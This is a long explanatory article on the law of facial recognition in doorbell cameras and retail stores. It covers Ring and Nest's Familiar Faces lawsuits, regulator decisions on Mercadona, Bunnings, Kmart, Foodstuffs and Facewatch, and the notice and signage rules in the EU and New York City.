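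Texas law also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a face scan for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. A householder watching a porch has no obvious commercial purpose, but a company that sells subscriptions does. According to EFF, Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle a suit alleging, among other things, that Nest cameras "indiscriminately capture the face geometry of any Texan". Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in a similar case and had earlier, as Facebook, paid $650 million in Illinois. All three cases were settled, so no court decided whether scanning passers-by at a front door broke the law in either state.

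Quebec also requires express consent and, unlike any American state, a report to a regulator. Anyone who wants to confirm people's identity with a process that records biometric characteristics must first report it to the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. Anyone who builds a biometric database must report it at least 60 days before using it, and the regulator can forbid the database or order it destroyed. A company would have to do this for a service in which it could not name most of the people whose faces it would store.

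Virginia's general privacy law, the Consumer Data Protection Act, requires companies to get consent before they process biometric data to identify someone. The state has no separate biometric law. The act's definition of biometric data excludes video recordings and "data generated therefrom", and a company can argue that this exclusion covers a template computed from doorbell video. The act protects people only when they act as individuals or members of a household, so it does not cover a courier at work. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. It applies to businesses that handle the data of many thousands of people, so householders have no duties under it.

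| Place | Consent to face recognition at a home door | Who can enforce it | Maximum sums | Ring's Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written release from the person scanned | The person, in court | $1,000 or $5,000 per person in most cases | Not offered |
| Texas | Consent, if the purpose is commercial | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation | Not offered |
| Quebec | Express consent, after a report to the regulator | Regulator, prosecutors and the person | C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, if higher | Not offered |
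| Virginia | Consent, but templates from video may be exempt | Attorney general | $7,500 per violation | Offered |
| United Kingdom | Explicit consent, unless the household exemption applies | Regulator and the person | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, if higher | Offered |

Ring turns off face recognition where a strict law has been enforced, or where a regulator must be notified of a database in advance. It also excludes Portland, Oregon, because the city bans private businesses from using face recognition. Google names only Illinois as a place where the feature is unavailable, although Texas sued it over Nest cameras. Britain does not fit the pattern, since its law is on paper at least as strict as that of Illinois. This may be because British law lets a supplier argue that the household is responsible, and because British courts have no equivalent of the fixed award that Illinois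 allows for each member of a large class.

EFF argues that the feature faces legal problems in many more places than those Ring excludes. At least 16 states have general privacy laws that often require opt-in consent for biometric data. Because Amazon itself collects, processes and stores visitors' faceprints, the duty to get consent could fall on Amazon, whatever it tells camera owners, and it has no way of asking everyone who walks up to a door. In Colorado, companies that jointly decide how to use biometric data must obtain consent. In Maryland, a company may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and passers-by have not requested one. Ring excludes none of these states.

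EFF's argument is strongest on Amazon's role and weakest on enforcement. EFF concedes that many of the state laws have loopholes and that only state regulators can enforce them. Virginia's exclusion of data generated from video is a major loophole. Washington, Amazon's home state, has never enforced its 2017 biometric law, but in 2023 it passed a stronger one that lets individuals sue. EFF wants regulators to test these laws against Ring, but so far private plaintiffs have brought most of the cases, in states whose laws gave them little support.

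### The 2026 lawsuits

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by his lawyers, Hecht Partners, Ring collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited the homes of friends and relatives. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature has collected, and a separate group of Virginians.

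Because Virginia's privacy act gives him no right to sue, his lawyers relied on older and broader laws:

- **Consumer protection.** They argue that collecting biometric data secretly is an unfair and deceptive practice, and that a breach of the privacy act is also a breach of Virginia's consumer protection act.
- **Appropriation.** Virginia bars the use of a person's "name, portrait, or picture" for trade without written consent. They say that Ring does this when it sells cameras on the strength of the feature.
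- **Computer crime.** A Virginia statute makes it an offence to examine someone's identifying information over a computer network without authority. They count face data as identifying information.
- **Intrusion upon seclusion.** This is a wrong in the judge-made law of many states, and covers highly offensive intrusions into someone's private affairs.

They also claimed negligence and unjust enrichment. To show that Sigwalt lost something of value, they valued one person's face data at $20 to $134. Those figures come from company web pages about savings and fraud prevention, so they measure what businesses gain from biometric systems, not what anyone would have paid Sigwalt for the data.

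Several of these claims look weak. The privacy act explicitly bars private suits, and the consumer protection claim relies on that act. The Supreme Court of Virginia said in 2002 that the state recognises only one of the traditional privacy wrongs, appropriation, which is a serious obstacle to a claim of intrusion upon seclusion under Virginia law. The appropriation statute concerns names and pictures, and a faceprint is a list of numbers, though Ring also stores photos. The computer crime statute requires the offender to review the information after learning that they have no authority, and it is unclear whether software comparing templates counts as review.

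Sigwalt's lawyers also treat Ring's exclusion of Illinois, Texas and Portland from the feature as proof that the company "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws". This shows that Ring can switch the feature off by location, but not that the law of another state requires it to.

In September Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs could not use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers had not authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

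Both grounds have force, but the evidence is weak partly because of the product's design. Sigwalt's complaint names no house, date or camera. He could ask his friends whether his face is in their libraries, because the owner can see every profile. A courier would have to ask at every door, and *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes Amazon's estimate that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If courts insist on proof of a particular scan before a case can proceed, the people these cameras scan most often will find it hardest to sue. Once someone proves a scan, the harm may be easier to establish. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the appeals court that covers Seattle and California held that making a face template without consent was a real enough injury for a federal lawsuit, though that case rested on the Illinois law.

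Other defendants make the same argument about evidence. In November Meta told an Illinois judge that people suing over AI training could not show that the company had used their photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

The Ring case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents them. Judge Kymberly Evanson is hearing the case. Amazon's motion is the latest step reported in the press, and she does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

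The suits against Google followed within weeks. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* reported the first, *Fennessy v. Google*, which Virginia residents filed in a California federal court at the end of June. California residents filed *Trevino v. Google* and *Miller v. Google* in July. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila combined the three on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and told the plaintiffs to file a single amended complaint by 19 October. Google's response was due on 1 December. No court has certified a class or found Google liable.

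The plaintiffs say that Nest cameras make and store faceprints of every passer-by, including children, and that Google does not disclose how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. The Virginia plaintiffs answer the objection about evidence by arguing that they cannot tell which cameras scanned them because Google "built the system to make that information virtually impossible" to obtain. Barbara Trevino of Glendale relies on California law, including the right to privacy in the state constitution, which people can enforce against companies as well as the government. That gives her a firmer basis than Sigwalt had in Virginia, but she still has to show that walking past a neighbour's door and into view of a camera is private enough for the right to apply.

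### The same courier in Chicago, Richmond and Manchester

Suppose Dan delivers a parcel to three terraced houses whose doors open onto the pavement. Each house has a Ring doorbell, and each owner wants an alert that reads "Dan at Front Door", but none of them has asked for his consent.

In Chicago the owner cannot turn the feature on, because Ring does not offer it in Illinois, so the phone shows only that a person is at the door. If it did, Ring would need a written release from Dan before scanning him. Without one, Dan could sue the company himself, even though he was at work and suffered no other harm. Google's version is also off in Illinois, but Apple's Home guide lists no excluded places. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple did not collect or possess the fingerprints and faces that customers stored on their own phones to unlock them, and Apple could argue the same about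 cameras. That might leave the owner open to a claim, because the Illinois act defines a "private entity" to include an individual. An owner in Chicago who enrols visitors with any camera should get their agreement in writing.

In Richmond, Virginia, the owner can turn on the feature today. Ring saves a profile of Dan on his first visit, and the owner names him. Ring advises American owners to tell people and to check the law, but an owner in Richmond will find no statute that clearly requires Dan's consent. The state privacy act does not bind the owner. It might bind Amazon, but Dan is working, so he is not a consumer under the act. If he visited the same house as a friend, he would be a consumer, but Amazon could then argue that a template made from video is not biometric data. Either way, only the attorney general could enforce the act. Dan's only other option is the class action, where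 he would have to show that Ring scanned him at a house he may not remember.

In Manchester the owner can also turn on the feature, and Dan has the strongest rights of the three. The doorbell covers the pavement, so the owner probably loses the household exemption and becomes a controller, most likely jointly with Ring. The owner's interest in security can justify filming Dan, but making a template of his face requires his explicit consent, which he has not given. Dan can complain to the regulator or claim compensation in court, including for distress, but he must first find out that the doorbell recognises faces, and nothing about it indicates that it does.

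The Manchester owner cannot fix this by asking Dan on his second visit, because Ring has already scanned his face. Ring has no setting that limits face scanning to people who have agreed to it. For a door that opens onto the pavement, the safe choice is to leave Familiar Faces off and keep the ordinary video.

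## When a shop or venue may scan everyone who enters

The householder in Manchester can leave Familiar Faces off, and the only loss is that alerts won't name visitors. A shop that wants to recognise returning thieves has to scan every customer, and it cannot get a signature or a recorded "yes" from each one at the door. It therefore needs a law that allows it to scan people without their consent.

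A few venues can still rely on consent. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says that if customers book ahead or hold a membership, the operator can explain the system and ask them before they visit. Anyone who refuses needs another way in that leaves them no worse off. A sign at the entrance does not amount to consent in Australia or Britain.

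### Legal routes without consent

British shops rely on the exception in Article 9 of the UK GDPR for "substantial public interest". The exception applies only through a national statute, and the Data Protection Act 2018 lists the purposes that qualify, including preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A shop must show that it needs the data for that purpose, that asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and that the result serves a substantial public interest beyond the shop's own profits. It must also write down how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

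Australia's Privacy Act 1988 likewise requires consent for biometric data, with exceptions. A business such as a shop may scan without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and getting consent is impracticable. It may also do so if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity affecting its business and reasonably believes that scanning is necessary to take appropriate action. Scanning without consent is also allowed when another law requires or authorises it. South Australia, for instance, requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use face recognition to keep out people barred from gambling.

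New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 allows a business to collect personal information without consent if it needs the information for a lawful purpose and the method is fair and not unreasonably intrusive. Since November 2025, a separate code has set stricter conditions for biometric data.

### The questions a shop has to answer

Regulators in these countries ask much the same questions, whichever exception a shop relies on.

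1. Is there a serious problem, and can the shop document it? Useful evidence includes records of assaults, of threats with weapons and of thefts by the same people. The shop that enrolled Petra after one theft would probably fail here, because the OAIC regards scanning everyone as disproportionate when the conduct involves neither violence nor repeated offending. So would Madison Square Garden's watchlist of lawyers, who threatened nobody. A chain cannot rely on the record of its worst branch either, if its other branches differ in layout, goods or risk.

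2. Does scanning reduce the problem? Accurate matching is only part of this. An alert achieves nothing if no one is free to respond, or if regular thieves have learned to cover their faces. The shop has to keep measuring after the cameras go live.

3. Would something less intrusive do? The OAIC's examples are good ordinary cameras, guards (including plain-clothes ones), staff training, court orders against known offenders and closer work with the police. An alternative does not have to work as well as face recognition to count. The shop must explain why it would not be practical or effective.

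4. Is the intrusion on all visitors proportionate to the benefit? The shop weighs the number of innocent people it scans, and the possible harm to them, against the harm it expects to prevent.

5. What safeguards are there? Regulators look at how fast the system deletes non-matches, who can add someone to the watchlist and on what evidence, when entries expire, and whether a trained person checks each alert before anyone acts on it. Good safeguards reduce the intrusion, so two systems with the same purpose can get different answers on proportionality.

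Five regulators' cases show how much depends on the details.

| Operator | People it looked for | Where and when | Faces that did not match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercadona, Spain | Convicted people whom courts had ordered to stay away | About 40 stores, 2020–21 | Deleted within 0.3 seconds | Unlawful (2021) |
| Bunnings, Australia | People it linked to theft, violence or organised crime | 62 or 63 stores, 2018–21 | Deleted within about 4 milliseconds | Unlawful (2024); tribunal allowed the scanning but not the lack of notice (2026) |
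| Kmart, Australia | People seeking fraudulent refunds | 28 stores, 2020–22 | Kept for a period that the regulator has not published | Unlawful (2025); under review |
| Foodstuffs North Island, New Zealand | Repeat offenders and their accomplices | 25 supermarkets, 2024 | Almost all deleted within a minute | Lawful, with conditions (2025) |
| Facewatch, United Kingdom | Suspects reported by client shops | Many retailers, ongoing | Deleted at once, according to Sainsbury's | No action after it made changes (2023) |

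### Mercadona

Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, began scanning customers in July 2020. Its watchlist was the narrowest of the five, because everyone on it had a criminal conviction and a court order to keep away from the chain's stores or staff.

The Spanish data-protection agency, the AEPD, still found the system unlawful in July 2021. The public-interest exception requires a statute, and Spain had none that let a private company scan the public for this purpose. In the agency's view, a court order against a named person did not authorise Mercadona to process the biometric data of everyone else who shopped there, including children. The agency also held that scanning all customers went beyond what was necessary, that Mercadona had not informed them properly, and that its risk assessment had left out its own employees, whom the cameras also scanned. The fines totalled €3.15 million,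 reduced to €2.52 million because Mercadona settled early. The company had ended the trial in May.

A Barcelona court had reached a similar view that February. Mercadona had asked to use face recognition to enforce bans on two convicted offenders, and the judges refused, partly because they thought the measure would protect the company's private interests rather than the public's.

Mercadona's face recognition system might have fared better in Britain, where the Data Protection Act 2018 provides the statutory basis that Spain lacked.

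### Bunnings

The hardware chain Bunnings and the discount department store chain Kmart belong to the Australian company Wesfarmers. Most of their customers learned about the face recognition cameras from CHOICE, a consumer organisation that investigated 25 large retailers and published the results in June 2022. After a customer backlash, both chains announced the following month that they would stop using the technology while the OAIC investigated, according to CHOICE's *OAIC finding against Bunnings*.

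Bunnings compared every customer's face with a database of people it considered a risk because of past crime or violence. The OAIC's *Bunnings determination* estimates that the cameras captured hundreds of thousands of people. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that the company had collected their data without consent and that no exception applied. Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the case afresh and decided on 4 February 2026 that the scanning itself was lawful.

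Bunnings had strong evidence of harm to its staff. Shawn Adams, who managed its Box Hill store in Melbourne, testified that threatening or abusive behaviour occurred every two to three days on average. The company also told the tribunal that 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses, according to InDaily Queensland's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The Nightly's *Bunnings wins appeal over use of facial recognition technology* reported that Wesfarmers had counted 13,500 threatening incidents in a year across all its retail chains, including more than 1,000 physical assaults.

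The tribunal also accepted that it is safer for staff to approach a known offender at the entrance than to challenge someone already holding stolen goods, according to OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*, written for workplace safety representatives. Bunnings stores are large, have several entrances, let customers drive in, and stock axes and screwdrivers within reach. Security experts told the tribunal that no other measure could reliably pick out repeat offenders there.

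*Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the Australian law firm KWM, sets out the two points of interpretation that decided the case.

The Commissioner defined the problem as all crime in Bunnings stores, which makes the system look weak because it cannot recognise a first-time thief. The tribunal defined it as repeat offending by known offenders, and on that definition no alternative was nearly as effective as face recognition. A retailer can make almost any tool look indispensable by defining the problem as the one the tool solves. However, Bunnings' figures suggest that repeat offenders did cause a substantial part of its losses.

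The tribunal asked whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds to believe that scanning was necessary, not whether it was in fact necessary. It read "necessary" as more than helpful but less than essential. Bunnings' view only had to be one that the evidence allowed, even if reasonable people could disagree with it. An Australian retailer can therefore win where a British or Spanish one would lose, because British and Spanish regulators decide for themselves whether the processing is necessary.

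Fast deletion helped Bunnings on proportionality, but the tribunal rejected the company's other argument, that holding a face in a computer's working memory for an average of 4.17 milliseconds was not "collecting" it. The tribunal held that collection requires no minimum time.

Bunnings lost on everything else. It had not told customers clearly that it was using face recognition, had not described the system in its privacy policy, and had never done a formal written risk assessment. Kind did not appeal. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* calls the ruling a useful case study for retailers, not a green light. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* takes a more worried view. The ruling supports Kind's reading because few shops share Bunnings's circumstances, such as selling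 axes to people who have driven in. But other chains will have their own records of abuse and their own definitions of the problem, and the tribunal's test gives them room to argue that their scanning is justified.

### Kmart

Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, describes a face recognition system meant to stop people taking goods off Kmart's shelves and "returning" them for money. Cameras took five or six images of each person at the entrance, and again at the returns counter. The software compared the face at the counter with the faces of everyone who had recently entered that store, and with a list of suspected refund fraudsters that all 28 stores shared. If a customer had no receipt or was on the list, staff could view footage of them entering, presumably to check whether they had brought the item with them.

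Kmart had to store the face of every shopper, including those who never went to the returns counter, whereas Bunnings needed each face only while comparing it.

Kind accepted that refund fraud was real and that Kmart could act against it. Kmart had included checking customers against the database in its description of that action, and she rejected that description. It was circular, because it made the database necessary by definition. She treated the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent refunds, and examined face recognition as one way to do that.

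On that basis she found the system only partly suitable, because it could not address several of the fraud methods Kmart had listed. The system caught few frauds and saved little money compared with Kmart's own estimate of the fraud and its revenue of A$9.2 billion in the 2020 financial year. Kmart could instead have put the returns counter at or before the entrance, tagged its goods electronically, or asked for receipts and identification. The company argued that an alternative counts only if it is equally effective. Kind disagreed because shops normally combine several imperfect measures.

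Kmart's own records also weakened its case. Wesfarmers' standards required a comparison with other options. Checklists from September 2021 to June 2022 listed one as scheduled, but Kind found no evidence that it took place.

The best evidence in Kmart's favour is the rise in threats after August 2024, when it began to require proof of purchase from customers who changed their minds about a product. Wesfarmers told the technology news site iTnews that between then and March 2025, threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% and other threatening incidents by 28% (*Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). The less intrusive measure may thus have led to more threats against staff. The figures do not show that cameras would have prevented this, because customers may also get angry when staff refuse them a refund based on video footage. The cameras had also been off for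 two years before the rise began, so switching them off did not cause it.

Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the decision, and hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). Kmart can now argue that its belief only had to be reasonable, and that Bunnings won on this point without a formal risk assessment. But it scanned everyone to save fairly small sums and kept their facial data, which counts against it.

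### Foodstuffs North Island

New Zealand has the best evidence on whether scanning works, because its regulator wanted the effect measured before deciding. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative whose stores include New World and Pak'nSave, had used face recognition since at least 2018. The public learned of it in November 2022, when the consumer organisation Consumer NZ found it in 29 stores. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner asked whether the company had recorded any effect on safety, and apparently it had not, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*. The Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it.

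The trial ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Scoop reported that 25 supermarkets scanned customers and a similar number without face recognition served as controls. Stores did not share their watchlists. According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, two trained staff members checked each match, and the company barred anyone from using the images to train software.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 scans. The daily count of more than 42,000 per store is far higher than a supermarket's number of customers because it includes repeated scans of the same person. The scans produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches but did not confirm the other 534, almost a third.

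Scarlatti, an analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16% and prevented about 100 events, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. According to RNZ (2024), staff approached the person in about half of the alerts, and the evaluators attributed about half of the reduction to those approaches. On these numbers, roughly 870 approaches prevented about 50 events, or one event for every 17 approaches. The cause of the remaining reduction is less clear. Some offenders may have stayed away, and staff may have been more watchful after an alert told them someone was in the store.

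The control stores make this evidence much stronger than a before-and-after comparison of the same shops, in which rising crime could have hidden a real benefit. Total retail crime at Foodstuffs North Island was 41% higher from July to September 2024 than a year earlier, according to its *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*.

Consumer NZ still doubted the numbers. The company had first announced that the trial avoided 130 assaults and cases of abuse. But it had reported the same number for all 320 of its stores over an earlier six months, and it refused to say how many incidents it had expected in the 25 trial stores. The final estimate of 100 does not resolve this. If 100 events were 16% of the total, the evaluators must have expected about 625 in the trial stores, so they were counting a much wider range of behaviour than the earlier statistics covered. The stores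 also logged their own incidents, and staff knew whether their store had the cameras. A modest reduction is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Webster found in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the system collected every visitor's face, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) warns that the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. The regulator therefore could not be confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, so human checks had to stay.

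The trial stores have kept using face recognition. *FSNI FRT PIA* (2026), Foodstuffs North Island's privacy assessment from August, says they intend to continue and relies on the inquiry for proof that the system works. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, also cites the North Island result in support of its own trial, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. That result comes from 25 stores that may have had more trouble than most, so it is weaker evidence for quieter stores.

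### Facewatch

Facewatch, which supplies Sainsbury's and many smaller British retailers, differs from the other four because it runs one system for many businesses. Local Government Lawyer reported that the British regulator, the ICO, examined live face recognition outside policing in 2021 and found that no organisation fully complied with the law. When the ICO closed its case on Facewatch, it said it had told the company in February 2022 that it had failed to balance its own and its clients' interests against the rights of the people it scanned. Big Brother Watch, which had complained about face recognition in shops, lists the provisions concerned, including the rules on lawful processing, biometric data, criminal allegations, storage periods and children.

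Facewatch limited its watchlist to repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, appointed a data-protection officer, and took steps to keep vulnerable people off the list. The ICO (2023) then accepted that the company had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime, and closed the case in March 2023 without a fine or an order. The regulator added that its decision covered specific issues at one point in time and was not a general approval of Facewatch or live face recognition.

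Facewatch afterwards advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data-protection law. The ICO called such statements misleading and asked the company to stop making them. A retailer that buys the service therefore cannot treat the 2023 outcome as clearance for its own stores and has to answer the questions for each one.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved British law in the retailers' favour by removing the general balancing exercise, which Facewatch failed in 2022, for data that a business needs to prevent or detect crime. A shop must still meet the stricter condition for biometric data by showing that the scanning is necessary and that there is a substantial public interest in it.

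### Who bears the intrusion

Retailers' case for scanning everyone is strongest when the danger is violence, the same people keep coming back, and the system immediately deletes everyone else's data. On this view a shopper loses almost nothing, because the computer holds a list of numbers describing their face for a few thousandths of a second and no person sees it. Shop assistants, meanwhile, are less likely to encounter someone who threatened them last week.

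Campaigners answer that the shop has still checked everyone to find a few. Foodstuffs' cameras scanned faces about two million times for each harmful event that the evaluators think this prevented. Campaigners argue that nobody would accept a guard at the door who compared each customer with a folder of photographs, and that doing it faster does not change the principle. But much of the objection to such a guard is that he would hold people up and stare at them, so the comparison is less persuasive for a machine that deletes a face almost immediately.

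Quick deletion helps only people who do not match, and it does not affect who is on the watchlist, so Big Brother Watch's objection to private blacklists is stronger. Mercadona's list was based on court orders. Each Foodstuffs store kept its own list, so an accusation affected a person only at the store that had made it. Facewatch's shared database is more useful against travelling thieves, but a mistaken or malicious entry is much more damaging because the person may have trouble buying food in several shops.

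Shops can also use the same cameras for a new purpose by adding names. The regulators' questions limit this as long as someone asks them again whenever the purpose changes.

### Whether scanning reduces theft

Foodstuffs measured harmful behaviour, so its 16% figure is weak evidence about theft. No comparable trial with control stores appears to exist for theft. The best-known British figures come from Sainsbury's, which says that crime and abuse fell by 46% in its two trial stores and that 92% of offenders did not return.

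The second figure, often given as nine in ten, is the share of people on the watchlist whom the store did not see again during the period it checked. It is not a success rate for the cameras, because some of those people would not have come back anyway. Many thieves steal only once from a given shop, on impulse or while passing through. If 80% of known thieves also stayed away from similar stores without the cameras, the cameras would account for 12 of the 92 percentage points.

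The trial's length also matters, because a thief whom staff enrolled in the seventh of its eight weeks had about a week to reappear. If thieves merely moved to another supermarket, the trial benefited Sainsbury's but not the public, and the law requires a public interest.

A high percentage of thieves staying away can also go with a much smaller saving, because some thieves cause far greater losses than others. At Bunnings, a tenth of offenders caused 66% of the losses. Suppose a store with the same pattern has 100 known thieves, and only eight come back, all of them among the worst ten. Then 92% have stayed away, but the eight who returned were responsible for about 53% of the losses. The percentage would also be 92% if the eight who returned were minor offenders and the worst had all stayed away.

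The 46% fall is closer to what a regulator needs because it is based on incidents instead of people. It is almost three times the Foodstuffs estimate. The two figures cover different offences, but a trial without control stores will often show a larger fall, because chains tend to start with stores that have recently had an unusually high number of offences, and that number usually drops anyway. Kmart's records suggest an even smaller effect than the Foodstuffs estimate, at least for refund fraud.

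There is fair evidence that scanning, combined with staff who respond, modestly reduces threats and abuse in supermarkets where these are a serious problem. The evidence that it reduces theft comes from retailers and would not satisfy a strict regulator.

### Rules written for face scanning

New Zealand has turned the regulators' questions into binding rules. Its Biometric Processing Privacy Code came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Before scanning anyone, a business must establish that the system is effective for a lawful purpose, that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably achieve the same purpose, that it has adopted suitable safeguards, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. If only the business benefits, the benefits must substantially outweigh the risks. The business must also consider the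 effects on Māori, for whom an image of the face can have particular cultural importance.

Because a shop cannot easily prove that a system works before installing it, the code allows a trial of up to six months, which the business can extend once. The other conditions apply from the first day. Foodstuffs ran a similar trial, monitored by the Commissioner. Kmart, which planned to review its system after a year and never did, would have broken this rule.

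Since January 2021, an ordinance in Portland, Oregon, has barred private entities from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, which include shops, hotels, restaurants and theatres. There are narrow exceptions, such as unlocking one's own phone or complying with another law that requires the technology. Anyone a business scans in breach of the ban can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. Even a store with Bunnings' record of violence would have no defence. The ban avoids arguments about proportionality, but it also rules out a system like the one in New Zealand that seems to have prevented some assaults. The ordinance does not cover private homes, so Ring and Blink appear to be more cautious than it requires when they withhold face recognition from doorbells in Portland.

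Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of live face recognition to identify people for law enforcement in places open to the public, with some exceptions. These places include privately owned shops. But law enforcement means work by the police or other authorities, or on their behalf, so the ban does not apply to a supermarket looking for its own shoplifters. It would probably apply if the supermarket scanned customers at the request of the police.

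Another ban, which does affect suppliers, forbids anyone to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. A shop that adds one suspect from the footage of a theft is not scraping indiscriminately.

For all other uses, the Act classes as high-risk any system that identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. The supplier must manage and document the risks, test for accuracy, and pass a conformity assessment before selling the system. The shop must put trained people in charge and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, the same check that Foodstuffs used. These duties apply whether or not the system is in a public place, so the maker of a doorbell that names visitors may face them too, but a householder who uses it for personal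 purposes does not.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

The high-risk label does not make scanning lawful under the GDPR. A shop in the EU still needs an exception under Article 9, and if it relies on the public interest exception, it also needs a national statute that allows the scanning. If Mercadona installed the same cameras in 2028 with every document the AI Act requires, but Spain had still not passed such a law, the AEPD could fine it again for the same reason.

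## How people are told that they are being scanned

A tribunal accepted that Bunnings could lawfully scan its customers, but the company still broke the law by not telling them clearly. Privacy laws usually treat notice as a separate duty that applies even where a shop does not need consent. Notice matters because people who do not know about a scan cannot avoid it, object to it or ask what happened to their data.

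A good notice does four things:

- It reaches people before the camera does, while they can still turn back.
- It makes clear that software identifies faces. "CCTV in operation" describes a camera that only records.
- It gives the purpose, the storage period and a contact.
- It leaves people a real choice.

Choice is the hardest of these to provide. Feng, Yao and Sadeh (2021), in *Designing Meaningful Privacy Choice Experiences for Users*, propose judging a privacy choice by whether it works, how little effort it takes, whether people know they have it, whether it covers everything that matters, and whether its design steers them. A supermarket that tells people who object to shop elsewhere does badly on effort if the nearest alternative is a bus ride away.

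### What the law requires

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a controller that collects data directly from people, including by filming them, must inform them at the time. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) lists the required information in its review of camera makers' privacy policies. It includes the controller's identity and contact details, the purpose and legal basis, who else receives the data, any transfer abroad, the storage period, and people's rights, including the right to complain to a regulator.

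People cannot read all that information as they walk in, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* recommend giving it in two layers. The first is a warning sign at about eye level, which people can read before they enter the monitored area. The sign need not show where the camera is, but people must be able to tell which area the camera covers so that they can avoid it. The sign gives the purpose of the processing, the controller's name, people's rights and the effects that would matter most to them. It must also mention anything that might surprise them, such as sending data to another company. If it does not mention storage or transmission, people should be able to trust that the footage is only watched live.

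The second layer is the full Article 13 information, on a sheet at the till, a poster or a web page. The sign has to point to it, and people should be able to read it without walking into the camera's view. The information should also be easy to get offline, so a web page alone is not enough.

The Board's example sign is headed "Video surveillance!" and was designed for cameras in general. A shop that copied it for face recognition would not tell customers that its cameras recognise faces, which is the fact most likely to surprise them. A British householder whose doorbell camera covers the pavement probably loses the household exemption, and so has the same duty to inform people as a shop.

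New York City has a much shorter rule, which applies only to businesses. Since July 2021, the New York City Administrative Code (2021) has required any shop, restaurant or entertainment venue that collects customers' biometric identifiers to put "a clear and conspicuous sign" near every customer entrance, in plain, simple language. Businesses need only post this sign to collect the data, whereas Illinois requires signed consent, as the legal news site JD Supra notes. The city also bars businesses from selling the data or otherwise profiting from it.

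Customers can sue over a missing sign, but they must first give the business 30 days to put one up. Troutman Pepper (2021), an American law firm, puts the damages at $500 to $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees. A shop that puts up the sign within the 30 days avoids the lawsuit, so it risks little by waiting until somebody complains.

The city's consumer agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), offers a ready-made sign, though businesses may design their own. DCWP's rule *Biometric Identifier Information* has governed these signs since January 2022. In public comments on the draft, the New York Civil Liberties Union objected that the sign's 35 words gave eye scans and voiceprints as examples but left out face recognition, the city council's main reason for passing the law. The draft sign also did not tell customers where to find a privacy policy. The Surveillance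 Technology Oversight Project, a local privacy group, predicted that nobody would notice one letter-size sheet of black text among a shop's other notices. It asked for a sign at least 11 by 17 inches, with the word "warning" in red.

### The signs at Wegmans

In January 2026 new signs appeared at the New York City stores of Wegmans, an American supermarket chain. They name face recognition, which the city's draft did not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes their plain explanation of biometric data: "This is information that can be used to identify or help identify you."

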